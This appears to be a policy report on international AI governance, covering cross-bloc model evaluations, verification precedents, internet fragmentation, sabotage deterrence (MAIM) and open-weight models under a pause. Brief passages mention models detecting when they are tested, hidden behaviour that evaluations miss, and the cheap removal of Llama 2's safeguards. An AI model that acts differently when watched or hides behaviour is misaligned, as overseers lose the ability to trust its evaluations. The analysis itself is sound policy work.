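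Even a short wait for a model's weights can limit outside testing. In July 2026 the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in the days between its launch and the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that they could run only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. Testing a closed model on a rival's servers would also let the rival read the test questions.

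Chinese researchers have tested American models using the access available to them. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a study of leading models from both countries. It used two thresholds, "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risk. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. The laboratory could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

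Nobody can withdraw the models that outsiders can test most thoroughly. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, according to a translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). By then anyone could have a copy of the model, but an early assessment would still help companies decide whether to use it and warn defenders what to prepare for.

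In a pause agreement, China's open-weight releases would give the United States a better view of Chinese models than China had of American ones. China might reasonably ask for access to closed American models in return. It might also tell its developers to stop publishing weights, which would remove most of what American testers now rely on. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept checks that give third parties access to confidential weights, so a general rule of mutual access looks unlikely.

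### When a rival's finding is believed

A government is more likely to believe a rival's finding if the finding is inconvenient for the rival. CAISI reported, for example, that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI also made its findings more credible by choosing its benchmarks before seeing the results and by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly.

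The politics around the reports have the opposite effect. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the 2025 evaluation as a test of "American vs. adversary AI", MeriTalk reported, and used it to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Since then, CAISI has published on Kimi K3 with the British institute despite the pause on reports. A Chinese reader could reasonably suspect that Washington publicises faults in Chinese models and keeps quiet about those in American ones. Suspicion of American assessments is already common. When Huxiu carried the think tank's report, the translator's introduction told readers that the report did not represent objective fact and asked them to read it critically.

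Repeating a test would settle some of these doubts, but DeepSeek did worst on tests it can access only in part or not at all. If CAISI published the questions, developers could train on them, and the test would lose its value. An institute could publish old questions once it had replaced them, or give them to a third country that both sides trusted.

Reassuring results are harder to believe than alarming ones. If a test shows that a model can break into a network, sceptics can ask for a demonstration, but no test can prove that a model has no hidden behaviour. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models can differ from others in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect", so a good score will not reassure the committee.

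### One result and several thresholds

Two institutes can also agree on every measurement and still disagree about what to do. Their joint report on Kimi K3 gives a single set of results. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models completed it in six and seven. The testers had disabled the American models' safeguards, which are active in the public versions. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

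| Possible rule | Kimi K3 | The two strongest American models |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict a model that ever completes the attack in ten attempts | restricted | restricted |
| Restrict a model that completes it at least half the time | allowed | restricted |
| Restrict a model that ever completes it, unless safeguards prevent misuse | restricted | allowed if their safeguards work |

Beijing would presumably prefer the second rule and Washington the third, even if both accepted the same test results. The first rule depends heavily on luck, though it looks neutral. With one success in ten attempts, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. If it is 10 percent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The simulated network also had no active defenders, so the governments could argue over whether the result applies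 to real networks.

Two AI developers have already responded differently when they could neither confirm nor rule out a biological danger. When the Shanghai AI Laboratory could not rule out that models had crossed its yellow line for biological risk, it called for more detailed study. Two months earlier, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its own threshold for help with biological weapons, and it applied stricter safeguards. The tests and most of the models differed between the two cases.

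The United States and China want opposite results on political content. CAISI measures how often a model agrees with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points and counts agreement as censorship. It reported that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of them in Chinese and 7 percent in English. A developer that lowered its model's rate of agreement in Chinese to satisfy American testers might fail the test it needs to pass to operate in China. Any shared standard would have to exclude political content and cover only dangers that both governments fear.

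### Shared facts without shared tests

The International AI Safety Report comes closest to a common account of those dangers. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, which China attended. About 100 experts, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the first full edition, published in January 2025. Their advisory panel had members nominated by 30 countries, including the United States and China, and by international organisations. The report reviews the evidence on what AI can do and what could go wrong, and makes no policy recommendations. The second edition, published in February 2026, warned that tests before release often fail to predict how a model will behave in use, and that models increasingly detect when they are being tested. China supported that edition, but the United States declined to back it.

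The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel does not cover military uses and may not prescribe policy. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two can come from any one country.

The work of these bodies suggests that experts from rival blocs can agree on a summary of the research even when their governments are at odds. Washington withheld its support in 2026. Neither body tests models itself, so both depend on what companies and institutes publish, and CAISI now publishes very little. An inspector also could not use a consensus on general risks to determine whether a particular model had exceeded a limit.

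Chatham House argues that international agreements cannot proceed without a shared basic assessment of risk, and cannot be enforced when compliance is always in dispute. SALT I partly supports this view. Washington and Moscow had no joint institute, and each counted the other's missile launchers with its own satellites, but they had agreed on what to count. Two AI blocs could likewise run their own tests on each other's open-weight models, provided they first agreed on the tasks, the number of attempts and the score that counts as too high.

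### The Common Criteria arrangement

Governments have already tried to accept one another's security tests of computer products. The Common Criteria are rules from the 1990s for evaluating products such as firewalls and smart cards. A manufacturer states what its product protects against, a licensed laboratory checks the claim and a national body certifies the result. The United States, Canada, Britain, France and Germany agreed in 1998 to recognise one another's certificates, and about 30 countries now take part. Some only accept certificates, and those that want to issue them must let experts from other members watch their certifiers at work.

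Members of the arrangement accept that a foreign laboratory did its work properly, but each government decides how much security it requires in the products it buys. An AI network could work the same way, with institutes accepting one another's measurements while each government sets its own limits. This would be enough for ordinary regulation but not for a pause agreement, which would fail if one side's limit were higher than the other would tolerate.

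China and Russia have adopted the text of the Common Criteria as national standards but have never joined the arrangement under which members recognise one another's certificates. A Chinese laboratory can therefore follow much the same procedure as a German one and produce a certificate that the United States does not recognise. A common method does not create trust in the people applying it, which is a reason to doubt that best-practice guides will bring rival institutes together.

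The members have also had limited trust in one another. They originally recognised certificates up to the fourth of seven levels of scrutiny. In 2014 they cut this to the second level, except for products with jointly written requirements, while a smaller European group continued to accept more demanding evaluations from one another. Members can refuse a certificate on national security grounds. A wide AI network might likewise agree only on basic tests, with a few close allies sharing the sensitive ones.

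European bodies certified some of Huawei's network equipment, but the United States excluded the company anyway. Britain inspected Huawei more closely. From 2010, a centre in Banbury, England, examined the company's source code under the supervision of British intelligence. The centre's oversight board reported in 2019 that it could offer only limited assurance, partly because the centre could not confirm that the code it had examined was the code running in British networks. In 2020 Britain ordered Huawei out of its 5G networks, mainly because new American sanctions would force the company to change its chip suppliers, and British officials no longer expected to be able to judge the equipment's security after that change.

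Open-weight models avoid one of the problems at Banbury, since a user can check that a downloaded file is identical to the one an institute tested. The developer of a closed model can change what runs behind the service at any time, and a foreign institute would have to trust the developer's assurance that nothing had changed.

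## Internet fragmentation and the survival of common technical rules

China and Russia share the internet's technical rules with countries they distrust, as they do the Common Criteria. Both governments block foreign services, yet their networks run on the same basic protocols as American ones. No treaty requires this, and no coalition punishes networks that use different protocols. If some AI safety rules could last in the same way, they would not need a dominant coalition to enforce them.

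### Shared protocols, separate services

Opening a web page involves several layers of technology. A phone first looks up the site's name in the *domain name system* (DNS), the internet's address book, which returns a numerical address. It then sends packets of data to that address using the Internet Protocol, which every network along the way supports. The phone checks the site's certificate to confirm that it has reached the real site, and the two set up an encrypted connection. An application, such as a browser or a messenger, can then display the content.

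| Layer | What rivals still share | What has separated |
|---|---|---|
| Cables, addresses and routing | the Internet Protocol and the way networks find routes | inspection of traffic; Russia plans its own system for validating routes |
| Naming | one global list of top-level domains, such as .com and .ru | Russia requires its networks to use a national copy; China's filter gives false answers |
| Certificates | the technical format | Russia issues its own, which most browsers don't trust |
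| Applications | some apps and much open-source software | messengers, search engines and social networks |
| Content | whatever the filters let through | much news and political discussion |

Mueller's *Internet Fragmentation Exists, But Not In the Way That You Think* explains how the upper layers can divide while the lower ones stay common. The internet consists of self-governing networks, and each decides which others to connect to and what traffic to accept. A country can therefore refuse most foreign traffic without changing the protocol.

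### China's filter and its platforms

China's border filter, the Great Firewall, works within the internet's common protocols. When someone in China looks up a banned site on their phone, equipment at or near the border detects the name and injects a false answer, which the phone accepts because it has the right format. *Mind the IP Gap* (2025) traces this technique back to at least 2002.

Much of what people in China do online never reaches the border. Batke and Edelson's *Service-Level Censorship* describes how messages on WeChat and posts on Weibo stay inside the country, where the companies must censor them to do business. The filter at the border keeps out most of these companies' foreign competitors. Volunteers' measurements, summarised by the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, show that connections from China to Google, Facebook, YouTube and X consistently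 fail.

Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak* reports that more than 500 gigabytes of internal files leaked in September 2025 from two of the organisations behind the Great Firewall. One of them, the company Geedge Networks, had built separate filtering systems for provinces including Xinjiang and Fujian. Human Rights in China's *Largest Ever GFW Data Leak Exposes China's Online Censorship System* reports that it had also supplied systems to internet providers in Myanmar, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Ethiopia. Common protocols make this trade easier, because equipment designed for Chinese networks can also inspect traffic abroad.

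By 2026 China had made it much harder to get around the filter with a *virtual private network* (VPN), which sends a user's traffic through a server elsewhere. State-approved VPNs remain legal, but the authorities can monitor them fairly easily, according to Batke and Edelson (2026). Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) says that just 4 percent of the traffic in leaked records from Xinjiang went outside China. Xinjiang is the most closely watched region, so the national figure may be higher.

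The authorities have also begun to pursue people who use unapproved VPNs. China Digital Times' *【CDT周报】第292期* (2026) describes tender documents for systems that would identify users by name, read encrypted traffic and keep evidence for punishment. IANS's *Internet censorship deepens in China as universities tighten surveillance of students* (2026) reports that universities made students sign pledges before a Communist Party meeting in October. These measures tighten control over users without changing the protocols.

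### Russia's tests of a sovereign internet

Russia has gone further than China in preparing to disconnect from the global internet. Its "sovereign internet" law took effect in November 2019, and officials called it a response to an aggressive American cybersecurity strategy. The law requires internet providers to install state equipment that can filter and reroute traffic. Since 2021 it has also required them to use a national DNS.

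Russia's national DNS is a kind of insurance. A phone's request for the address of a .ru site normally starts at one of the *root servers*, which direct it to the servers for .ru. Organisations outside Russia manage the root servers. If those servers stopped answering for .ru, a Russian copy of the root could keep the country's sites reachable at home.

Human Rights Watch's *Disrupted, Throttled, and Blocked* (2025) counts at least seven Russian internet isolation drills since December 2019 and says the government has not disclosed the results. Officials declared the Russian internet ready for isolation after the first drill, according to The Moscow Times (2019). In summer 2021, unnamed sources said a month of tests had been successful and had covered the ability to physically disconnect the Russian internet, but TechCentral could not establish how long any disconnection lasted.

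The most revealing test came in December 2024, when Russia cut several regions off from foreign services. Local apps failed too, according to the Internet Society's *Russia Disconnects Several Regions From the Global Internet* (2024), and Human Rights Watch reports that some people couldn't order a taxi through Yandex, a Russian company. Russia can evidently isolate a region, but there is little public evidence that its own services would keep working if the whole country disconnected. The equipment used for such shutdowns has been much more useful for everyday censorship.

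In 2025 that equipment could already block everything except approved sites, though Human Rights Watch's interviewees said the government wasn't yet using this function. Russia now has a "whitelist" of services that stay available when the authorities shut down mobile internet. They say they shut it down because Ukrainian drones use it to navigate. The list had spread to 77 regions by August 2026, according to *Интернет-операторам велели создать для россиян отдельную сеть* (2026), from The Moscow Times' Russian service. The digital ministry also told hosting companies to move whitelisted sites to separate blocks of addresses, so that banned sites could not share an approved address. In November the minister said the list, with more than 900 services, was near its technical limit, according to Kommersant's *Шадаев заявил о близости предела для расширения «белого списка»* (2026).

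These restrictions have hurt Russia. The Straits Times' *Two phones and an app* (2026) describes a mobile outage of nearly three weeks in Moscow in March, along with disruption to banking, transport and online shops. When major sites began blocking visitors who used VPNs, traffic to the retailer Wildberries fell 10 percent. President Putin's approval rating dropped from 75.1 percent in February to 65.6 percent in April, although prices, taxes and the war probably contributed. That month he told officials that focusing only on bans was "counterproductive". The pressure continued in other forms. In July, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Mobile Carriers Waive Data Fees for State-Backed Max Messenger* (2026), mobile carriers stopped charging for data used by the state-backed messenger Max.

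Draft rules in Russia would let the internet censor order companies to suspend the .ru names of sites it has already blocked, according to Meduza's *Russia could soon make some blocked websites disappear worldwide* (2026). An ordinary block works only inside Russia, but a suspended name stops working everywhere because the rest of the world still relies on Russia's registry to find .ru sites. Russia would lose this power over readers abroad if it left the common naming system.

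### The steward of the naming system

For years the United States could in principle have removed another country's domain. ICANN, a Californian nonprofit founded in 1998, managed the list of top-level domains, but the US Commerce Department had to approve each change. After Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013, other governments pressed harder for Washington to give up this role. In 2014 the department offered to do so, provided that no government or group of governments took its place. Its contract with ICANN expired on 1 October 2016, after a federal judge refused a request from four US states to stop the handover.

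The handover changed little about how the system runs day to day, and Russia still passed its 2019 law. ICANN is still subject to American law, so a government that distrusts Washington has some reason to keep a backup.

Four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Ukraine's digital minister asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domains, help cancel their certificates and shut down root servers in Russia (Fedorov, 2022). ICANN's president, Göran Marby, replied that changes to a country's domain have to come from authorised parties in that country, that independent operators run the root servers, and that ICANN doesn't issue certificates. In his letter, reproduced in *Ukraine asks ICANN for sanctions targeting Russia. ICANN refuses!* (Zournas, 2022), he wrote that ICANN existed to make the internet work and had "no sanction-levying authority". RIPE NCC, which allocates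 internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, also turned Ukraine down.

In *More than Names and Numbers?*, Lischewski (2022) thought the refusal to revoke Russia's domains was predictable but that the meaning of neutrality in this case remained unsettled. Ukraine could fairly say that keeping the system running helped the country that had attacked it. But revoking the domains would have given every government at odds with the West a reason to build its own domain name root.

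Certificates show how this might have gone. Some foreign companies stopped issuing them to Russian sites after the 2022 sanctions. Russia then set up its own issuer, but Human Rights Watch reports that no commonly used browser trusts it except the Russian browsers Yandex and Atom. Some Russian sites now require visitors to install a state certificate that could let the government read their encrypted traffic. Both sides still use the same technical format, but they no longer trust the same issuers. The comparison is imperfect because Russia had prepared a substitute for the root before anyone threatened to withdraw the root itself. But Russia has used its own certificates much more than its ability to leave the shared root.

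The US government has been less restrained with domains that American companies run. In June 2021 it seized 33 sites used by an Iranian state media group, many of them under .com. Iran's Press TV soon returned under .ir, which the United States had no practical way to seize without interfering with the root. Sanctions can also make companies overcautious. Zhivov (2024) complained to ICANN about a denied registration under .aero, a domain managed by an American company, and argued that the sanctions explicitly exempt domain names.

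### Huawei's New IP proposal

China's best-known attempt to change the lowest layer was *New IP*. Huawei presented it in 2019 at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency in which governments vote. Chinese state telecoms companies and China's industry ministry supported the proposal. Huawei argued that the existing protocols would not cope with holographic calls, remote surgery or satellite networks, and proposed more flexible addresses and security features built into the network.

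The Internet Engineering Task Force, the mostly volunteer body that maintains the Internet Protocol, replied that existing standards could evolve to meet these needs. Other critics feared the new features would help governments identify users and cut them off. ITU groups declined to take up the proposal in 2020, and parts of it later reappeared under other names. Any ITU standard would have been voluntary, and a network that adopted it alone would still have needed the old protocol to reach everyone else. China has instead moved hundreds of millions of users to IPv6, the newer version of the existing protocol.

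### Splitting or aligning with borders

The Internet Society's *Russia’s National DNS* argues that a compulsory national naming system fragments the global internet. If two copies of the root come to differ, the same name might lead to different places in Russia and abroad. Mueller thinks "fragmentation" is the wrong word for most of what governments do. He calls it *alignment*, an attempt to fit a global network to the borders of states through filtering, local data storage and a preference for local companies. He thinks it does real harm, but he expects the common protocols to survive because a network is more useful when more people are on it.

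The evidence since Mueller wrote supports him on protocols. Russia has spent seven years building the means to disconnect from the global internet, yet it is now drafting rules that depend on staying connected. His view is less helpful for a Russian who can reach only 900 approved services during a shutdown, and who has lost the global internet even though every packet still follows the Internet Protocol. The Internet Society's concern about naming also remains reasonable, because a country with a tested backup naming system could disconnect quickly in a crisis.

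### When common rules enforce themselves

In Gan's pause game, a government gains by advancing in secret while its rival waits, so the pause needs monitoring and a threat of punishment. Shared network protocols need neither, because a network that adopts an incompatible protocol by itself loses contact with the others.

When a country leaves the global internet, its own users lose more than anyone else. Russia has roughly 2 percent of the world's internet users. If every possible contact were equally valuable, a Russian user would lose about 98 percent of that value and users elsewhere would lose about 2 percent. For China, with nearly a fifth of all users, the figures would be about 80 and 20 percent. These figures exaggerate the loss, since most people mainly use services in their own language. Exporters, banks and scientists would lose the most, which may be why China still permits approved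 VPNs.

Staying on the common network had few drawbacks for two other reasons. The stewards did not use the root as a weapon, so governments could rely on it even during a war. The common rules also left governments free to do what mattered most to them. China and Russia could censor, spy and promote their own companies without leaving, so an incompatible network offered them little more.

Participants therefore follow common technical rules without outside enforcement if leaving would harm them more than staying, counting the risk that someone will use the shared system against them. That risk became real for China with American chip controls, and China has accepted a shortage to build up its own supplier. Chinese developers who move to Huawei's chips also leave behind Nvidia's programming platform CUDA, which Weymouth describes as the de facto standard for AI development, under rules that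 one company sets.

Even on the internet, safety rules often bring little benefit to those who follow them. Since 2000, the Internet Engineering Task Force has recommended that networks block outgoing packets with forged sender addresses, which attackers use to flood other people's sites. A network that follows this advice bears the cost of protecting others, and many networks still don't follow it. IPv6, the newer version of the Internet Protocol, has had a milder form of the problem. Hill's *States, Governance, and Internet Fragmentation* credits Mueller with explaining its slow uptake by network effects, since early adopters gained little while most others used the old version.

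### AI rules that might last between blocs

Limits on training are not self-enforcing, because a developer that exceeds them gets a better model, and that model doesn't have to interoperate with a rival's models to write software or find security flaws. Governments can also require national models, and those models can still be useful. Russia's AI law, in force since September 2026, offers developers state support and possibly protected markets if they meet conditions such as Russian ownership and conformity with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", according to *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026).

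Agent protocols are more promising. An AI agent that books a hotel or buys parts has to communicate with other companies' systems. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (2024) connects models to outside tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent (2025) lets agents from different developers work together. A protocol could require each agent to show who is responsible for it and what it is allowed to do. If banks and shops turned away agents without this information, a developer in either bloc would lose business by leaving it out. But if the check were optional, shops might skip it to avoid losing a sale, much as networks still let through traffic with forged addresses.

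Rival governments might also refuse to recognise each other's agent identities, as happened with certificates. Stewardship could be another weak point, because both protocols now belong to projects under the Linux Foundation, an American nonprofit. In October 2024 the Linux kernel project removed about a dozen Russian developers from its list of maintainers because of sanctions, and Russia's digital ministry responded by proposing a separate community. The code stayed open to everyone, but a bloc that expects to lose influence over a protocol may prefer to write its own.

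Common formats may spread for labels that prove content is authentic, because publishers gain from using them. A news agency that wants readers to believe its photographs, for example, has reason to sign them in a format that phones and platforms everywhere can read. Labels that mark content as AI-generated will still depend on law, since anyone making a fake gains by removing them. China has required both visible labels and hidden markers on AI-generated content since September 2025. If the hidden markers used a shared format, platforms elsewhere could recognise Chinese AI content, unless someone had removed the markers.

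Incident reports are harder to keep sharing across blocs, as software security shows. The American-funded CVE list gives each publicly known flaw a number, and companies in China use it too because everyone benefits from using the same label. But since 2021 Chinese law has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days, so the government may learn of some before the public does. Rival blocs could similarly agree on how to describe an AI accident and still hide the serious ones. A developer that publishes nothing can read everyone else's reports, unless access is limited to those who contribute.

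The CVE list also shows that a steward can put a common system at risk through neglect. American funding for the list nearly lapsed in April 2025 before a last-minute extension. The EU opened its own vulnerability database the following month, although it had planned to do so before the funding trouble.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The internet's common rules began under American dominance. The US government paid for much of the early research, and the Internet Protocol had beaten competing protocols by the early 1990s, before most governments took notice. The internet's later history shows that rivals can keep common rules once everyone depends on them, but it is much weaker evidence that rival blocs could create new ones. AI safety has few rules that both blocs already depend on.

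Connection can also be dangerous. In September 2022 a Russian official said the state had seriously considered cutting its network off because of cyberattacks. If foreign AI agents became capable of doing great damage, a government might decide that disconnecting was safer. It would then no longer have to follow a common agent protocol, just when the protocol's safety checks mattered most.

The internet also works despite a great deal of misconduct. It has survived more than two decades of false answers from China's filter because most of the harm falls on people in China. With the most dangerous kinds of AI, a single developer that ignored the rules could harm everyone, however many others found it worthwhile to comply.

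## Countries and models outside an agreement

Any limit on AI must deal with those who refuse it, and the stricter the limit, the more they gain by refusing. If the members of an agreement stop training new models, a country outside it can hire the researchers they no longer need and catch up while the members' best models stay the same. Members can offer outsiders incentives to join, deny them chips, or stop their projects by force.

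### Non-members in the MIRI draft

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI uses all of these methods, and its main inducement is access to chips. Only members would be allowed to own or run AI hardware that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Members could buy AI chips with a presumption of approval and would not have to fear an attack on their data centres.

This offer is worth most to a country with no other supplier. If rival blocs compete for partners, the inducements they offer can spread the technology instead. In the 1950s the United States gave research reactors and training to dozens of countries under Atoms for Peace, while the Soviet Union helped China work towards a nuclear bomb until relations between them broke down.

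Members would by default refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the machines that make them. They would also need authorization to sell outsiders most other chips made with processes introduced since about 2011, including parts for cars and routers. Outsiders could still rent computing power in members' monitored data centres. A country leaving the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment.

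If sanctions and appeals to the UN Security Council failed, a member could sabotage, seize or bomb an outsider's AI hardware. In an emergency, it could do so without trying those steps first. It would have to state its reasons and say when it would stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council would review each attack only afterwards. Because the council would decide by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

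Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to win over or suppress every other developer, assuming that both are very worried about superintelligence. If Washington were more worried than Beijing, it might want to bomb a data centre in a country that Beijing preferred to protect. Scher and colleagues also concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme.

### Mutual sabotage as deterrence

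Governments can threaten sabotage without any agreement. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They designed it for rivals with no authority above them. It would work roughly like this:

- A government concludes that its survival would be in danger if a rival alone had superintelligence, or built one and lost control of it.
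- It spies on the rival's projects and watches for a red line, such as a large fleet of AIs designing their successors without human help.
- If a project crosses the line, the government starts with covert sabotage. It can move on to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI.
- The rival expects to lose its project and holds back. The two governments then negotiate inspections, so that neither attacks by mistake.

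Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than to punish an attack as in nuclear deterrence. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that frontier AI is easy to disrupt now because its data centres are too large and hot to bury easily and most laboratories have poor security.

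The threat works only if a government can see a rival's project, reach it and damage it without starting a war that neither side can control. Critics doubt that these conditions can be met. Jason Ross Arnold points out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies can count chips and data centres more easily than they can notice a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. A government might also attack a rival that was only stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service.

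David Abecassis argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the plan is circular because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections a government can't tell when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months or years between automated research and superintelligence, and that a red line can be vague. American generals have never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet rivals seem reluctant to test the limit.

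Vagueness is a bigger problem when the forbidden activity grows gradually. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that the early stages of AI speeding up its own development are arguably already visible in the work of coding agents. It would be hard to say when such a process became a violation.

Sabotage may also only delay a project, since a developer whose training run is corrupted can go back to its last good copy. According to Abecassis, the Stuxnet worm probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have. In the tabletop exercises he had seen, sabotage slowed AI development but never halted it. Critics from the RAND Corporation added that a government that gives up its project loses as much as one whose project is destroyed, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat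 would still make the riskiest methods less attractive and force the rival to spend money on protection. This is a good case that the plan would slow a rival down, but it was originally presented as a way to deter one.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether either country could gain a decisive advantage when the two are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a small lead into a very large one.

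In a later essay, Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates the chance that the threat would work, using China as the saboteur:

- There is a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60 percent chance that it will delay American development by at least six months through sabotage.
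- If it does, there is a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down.

Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. By the same figures, there is a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. These are one researcher's guesses, but if they are right, the plan would produce about two dangerous confrontations for every three successes.

Hendrycks and Khoja say the danger of escalation comes from the race for superintelligence and would exist with or without their plan. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, agree that a race makes escalation more likely. But they expect deterrence to work only temporarily, because better hardware and algorithms will keep changing what a government has to watch and attack.

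### Many projects and several saboteurs

The plan becomes less reliable as the number of projects grows. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, some spread over several sites. Suppose an intelligence service has a 90 percent chance of noticing a dangerous step at any one project, and a 5 percent chance each year of mistaking that project's harmless work for one. If these chances are independent across projects, they combine as follows.

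| Projects to watch | Chance of noticing the step at every project, if all take it | Chance of at least one false alarm in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 10% |
| 12 | 28% | 46% |
| 30 | 4% | 79% |

Matters would also get worse if more governments could carry out sabotage, because the most frightened of them would in effect set the red line. An understanding between the US and China would not bind Russia, which Delaney thinks has more reason than China to attack because it has little hope of competing in AI.

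Chatham House reports that Iran targeted American-owned data centres in the Gulf in early 2026, partly to complicate military operations and partly to damage the Gulf states' plans for AI. A middle-sized power can therefore threaten such sites, but the attacks are not evidence that it can deter anyone from building a more capable model.

Separate technology would remove one reason for rival blocs to hold back from cyberattacks. Chatham House notes that the 2017 NotPetya attack, which was aimed at Ukraine, did about $10 billion of damage worldwide and also hit Russian companies. The less a government's computers have in common with its rival's, the less it has to fear that an attack will spread back to it. Mutual sabotage can therefore still work without a dominant coalition, but it works best against a few large projects, and only while frontier AI needs so many chips that small projects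 can't compete.

### Models that nobody can recall

People can copy open-weight models from one bloc to another as easily as any other file. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained by mid-2025 with more compute than their draft agreement would allow. Many had public weights, so the draft does not try to stop people using them. It limits further training of such models to 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new ones. The largest cluster that needs no monitoring, 16 H100s, would take about six months to do that much training at 40 percent of its rated speed.

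Removing a model's safeguards takes much less computing. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed them from the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200. The draft's limits also allow running a large model. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and a trillion-parameter model needs about 1,000 at one byte per parameter. Anyone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore run one of the largest open models in private. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if merely running a model could cause a catastrophe, governments would also have to control its use, which would be more intrusive.

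The best open-weight models available when a pause began would set a minimum for what every outsider could do. Each month of delay before the pause would raise that minimum. Once the pause began, it would rise more slowly, since nobody could legally train a stronger model from scratch, but people would still find better ways to prompt old models and connect them to tools. Denying chips to outsiders would limit how many copies they could run, which would help against a cyberattack that needs thousands of agents. But one copy may be enough to advise someone on making a pathogen.

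A government that makes its own developers withhold a dangerous model gains only the months until someone elsewhere publishes an equally capable one. Defenders can use that time to fix security flaws, so the rule may still be worthwhile. The delay would be much longer if China adopted the rule too, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. But a single developer in any country could undo even a worldwide rule by publishing one model's weights. Chatham House also expects that some governments may advertise their AI's lack of safeguards as a selling point.

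China would also give up influence if it stopped releasing open-weight models. Chatham House explains that these models let smaller countries adapt AI to their own languages and avoid depending on one foreign company. These countries would lose most from a ban on publication. The two powers could offer them access to models running in American or Chinese data centres, but that would leave them dependent on foreign providers again.

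### What middle powers can do

Some countries outside a two-power agreement make things that both powers need. Chatham House describes ASML's monopoly as a bargaining chip for the Netherlands, and TSMC gives Taiwan a similar one. Chatham House suggests four options for such middle powers: specializing in one part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, pooling resources with one another, or buying from several suppliers to stay flexible. Countries that pool resources could build an AI model together, much as European countries formed Airbus to compete with larger aircraft makers. All four options are ways to secure access to AI or gain bargaining power. A joint model would do little to limit dangerous AI, and it would add another project for everyone else to monitor.

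In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Alex Amadori and colleagues propose a coalition whose members would restrict AI among themselves and put growing economic pressure on any country that pursued superintelligence. The coalition would not wait for either superpower to join, and its pressure on outsiders would increase as more countries joined.

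The supply chain gives this coalition much more power over the United States than over China. American companies depend on processors from Taiwan and memory mostly from South Korea. China already manages without extreme ultraviolet machines, so it would lose less from a new embargo. A coalition that cut off both would slow the American companies most and help China catch up. Even a complete embargo would only stop both countries from adding chips, and training could continue on those already in data centres.

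Washington could retaliate. ASML's most advanced machines use light sources from its subsidiary in California, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on American military protection. These countries would take a great risk by trying to force the United States to stop. They could more safely ask for something in return for joining an agreement that Washington and Beijing already wanted.

Countries without nuclear weapons have tried to restrain the powers that have them. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. It took effect in 2021, but no nuclear-armed country has joined. Its supporters had moral arguments but sold little that the nuclear powers needed. The chip suppliers have more leverage, but most of them depend on one of the countries they would have to pressure.

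### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the suppliers' group

The best precedent for two hostile blocs restraining all other countries is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated it while American troops were fighting a North Vietnamese army that the Soviet Union was arming.

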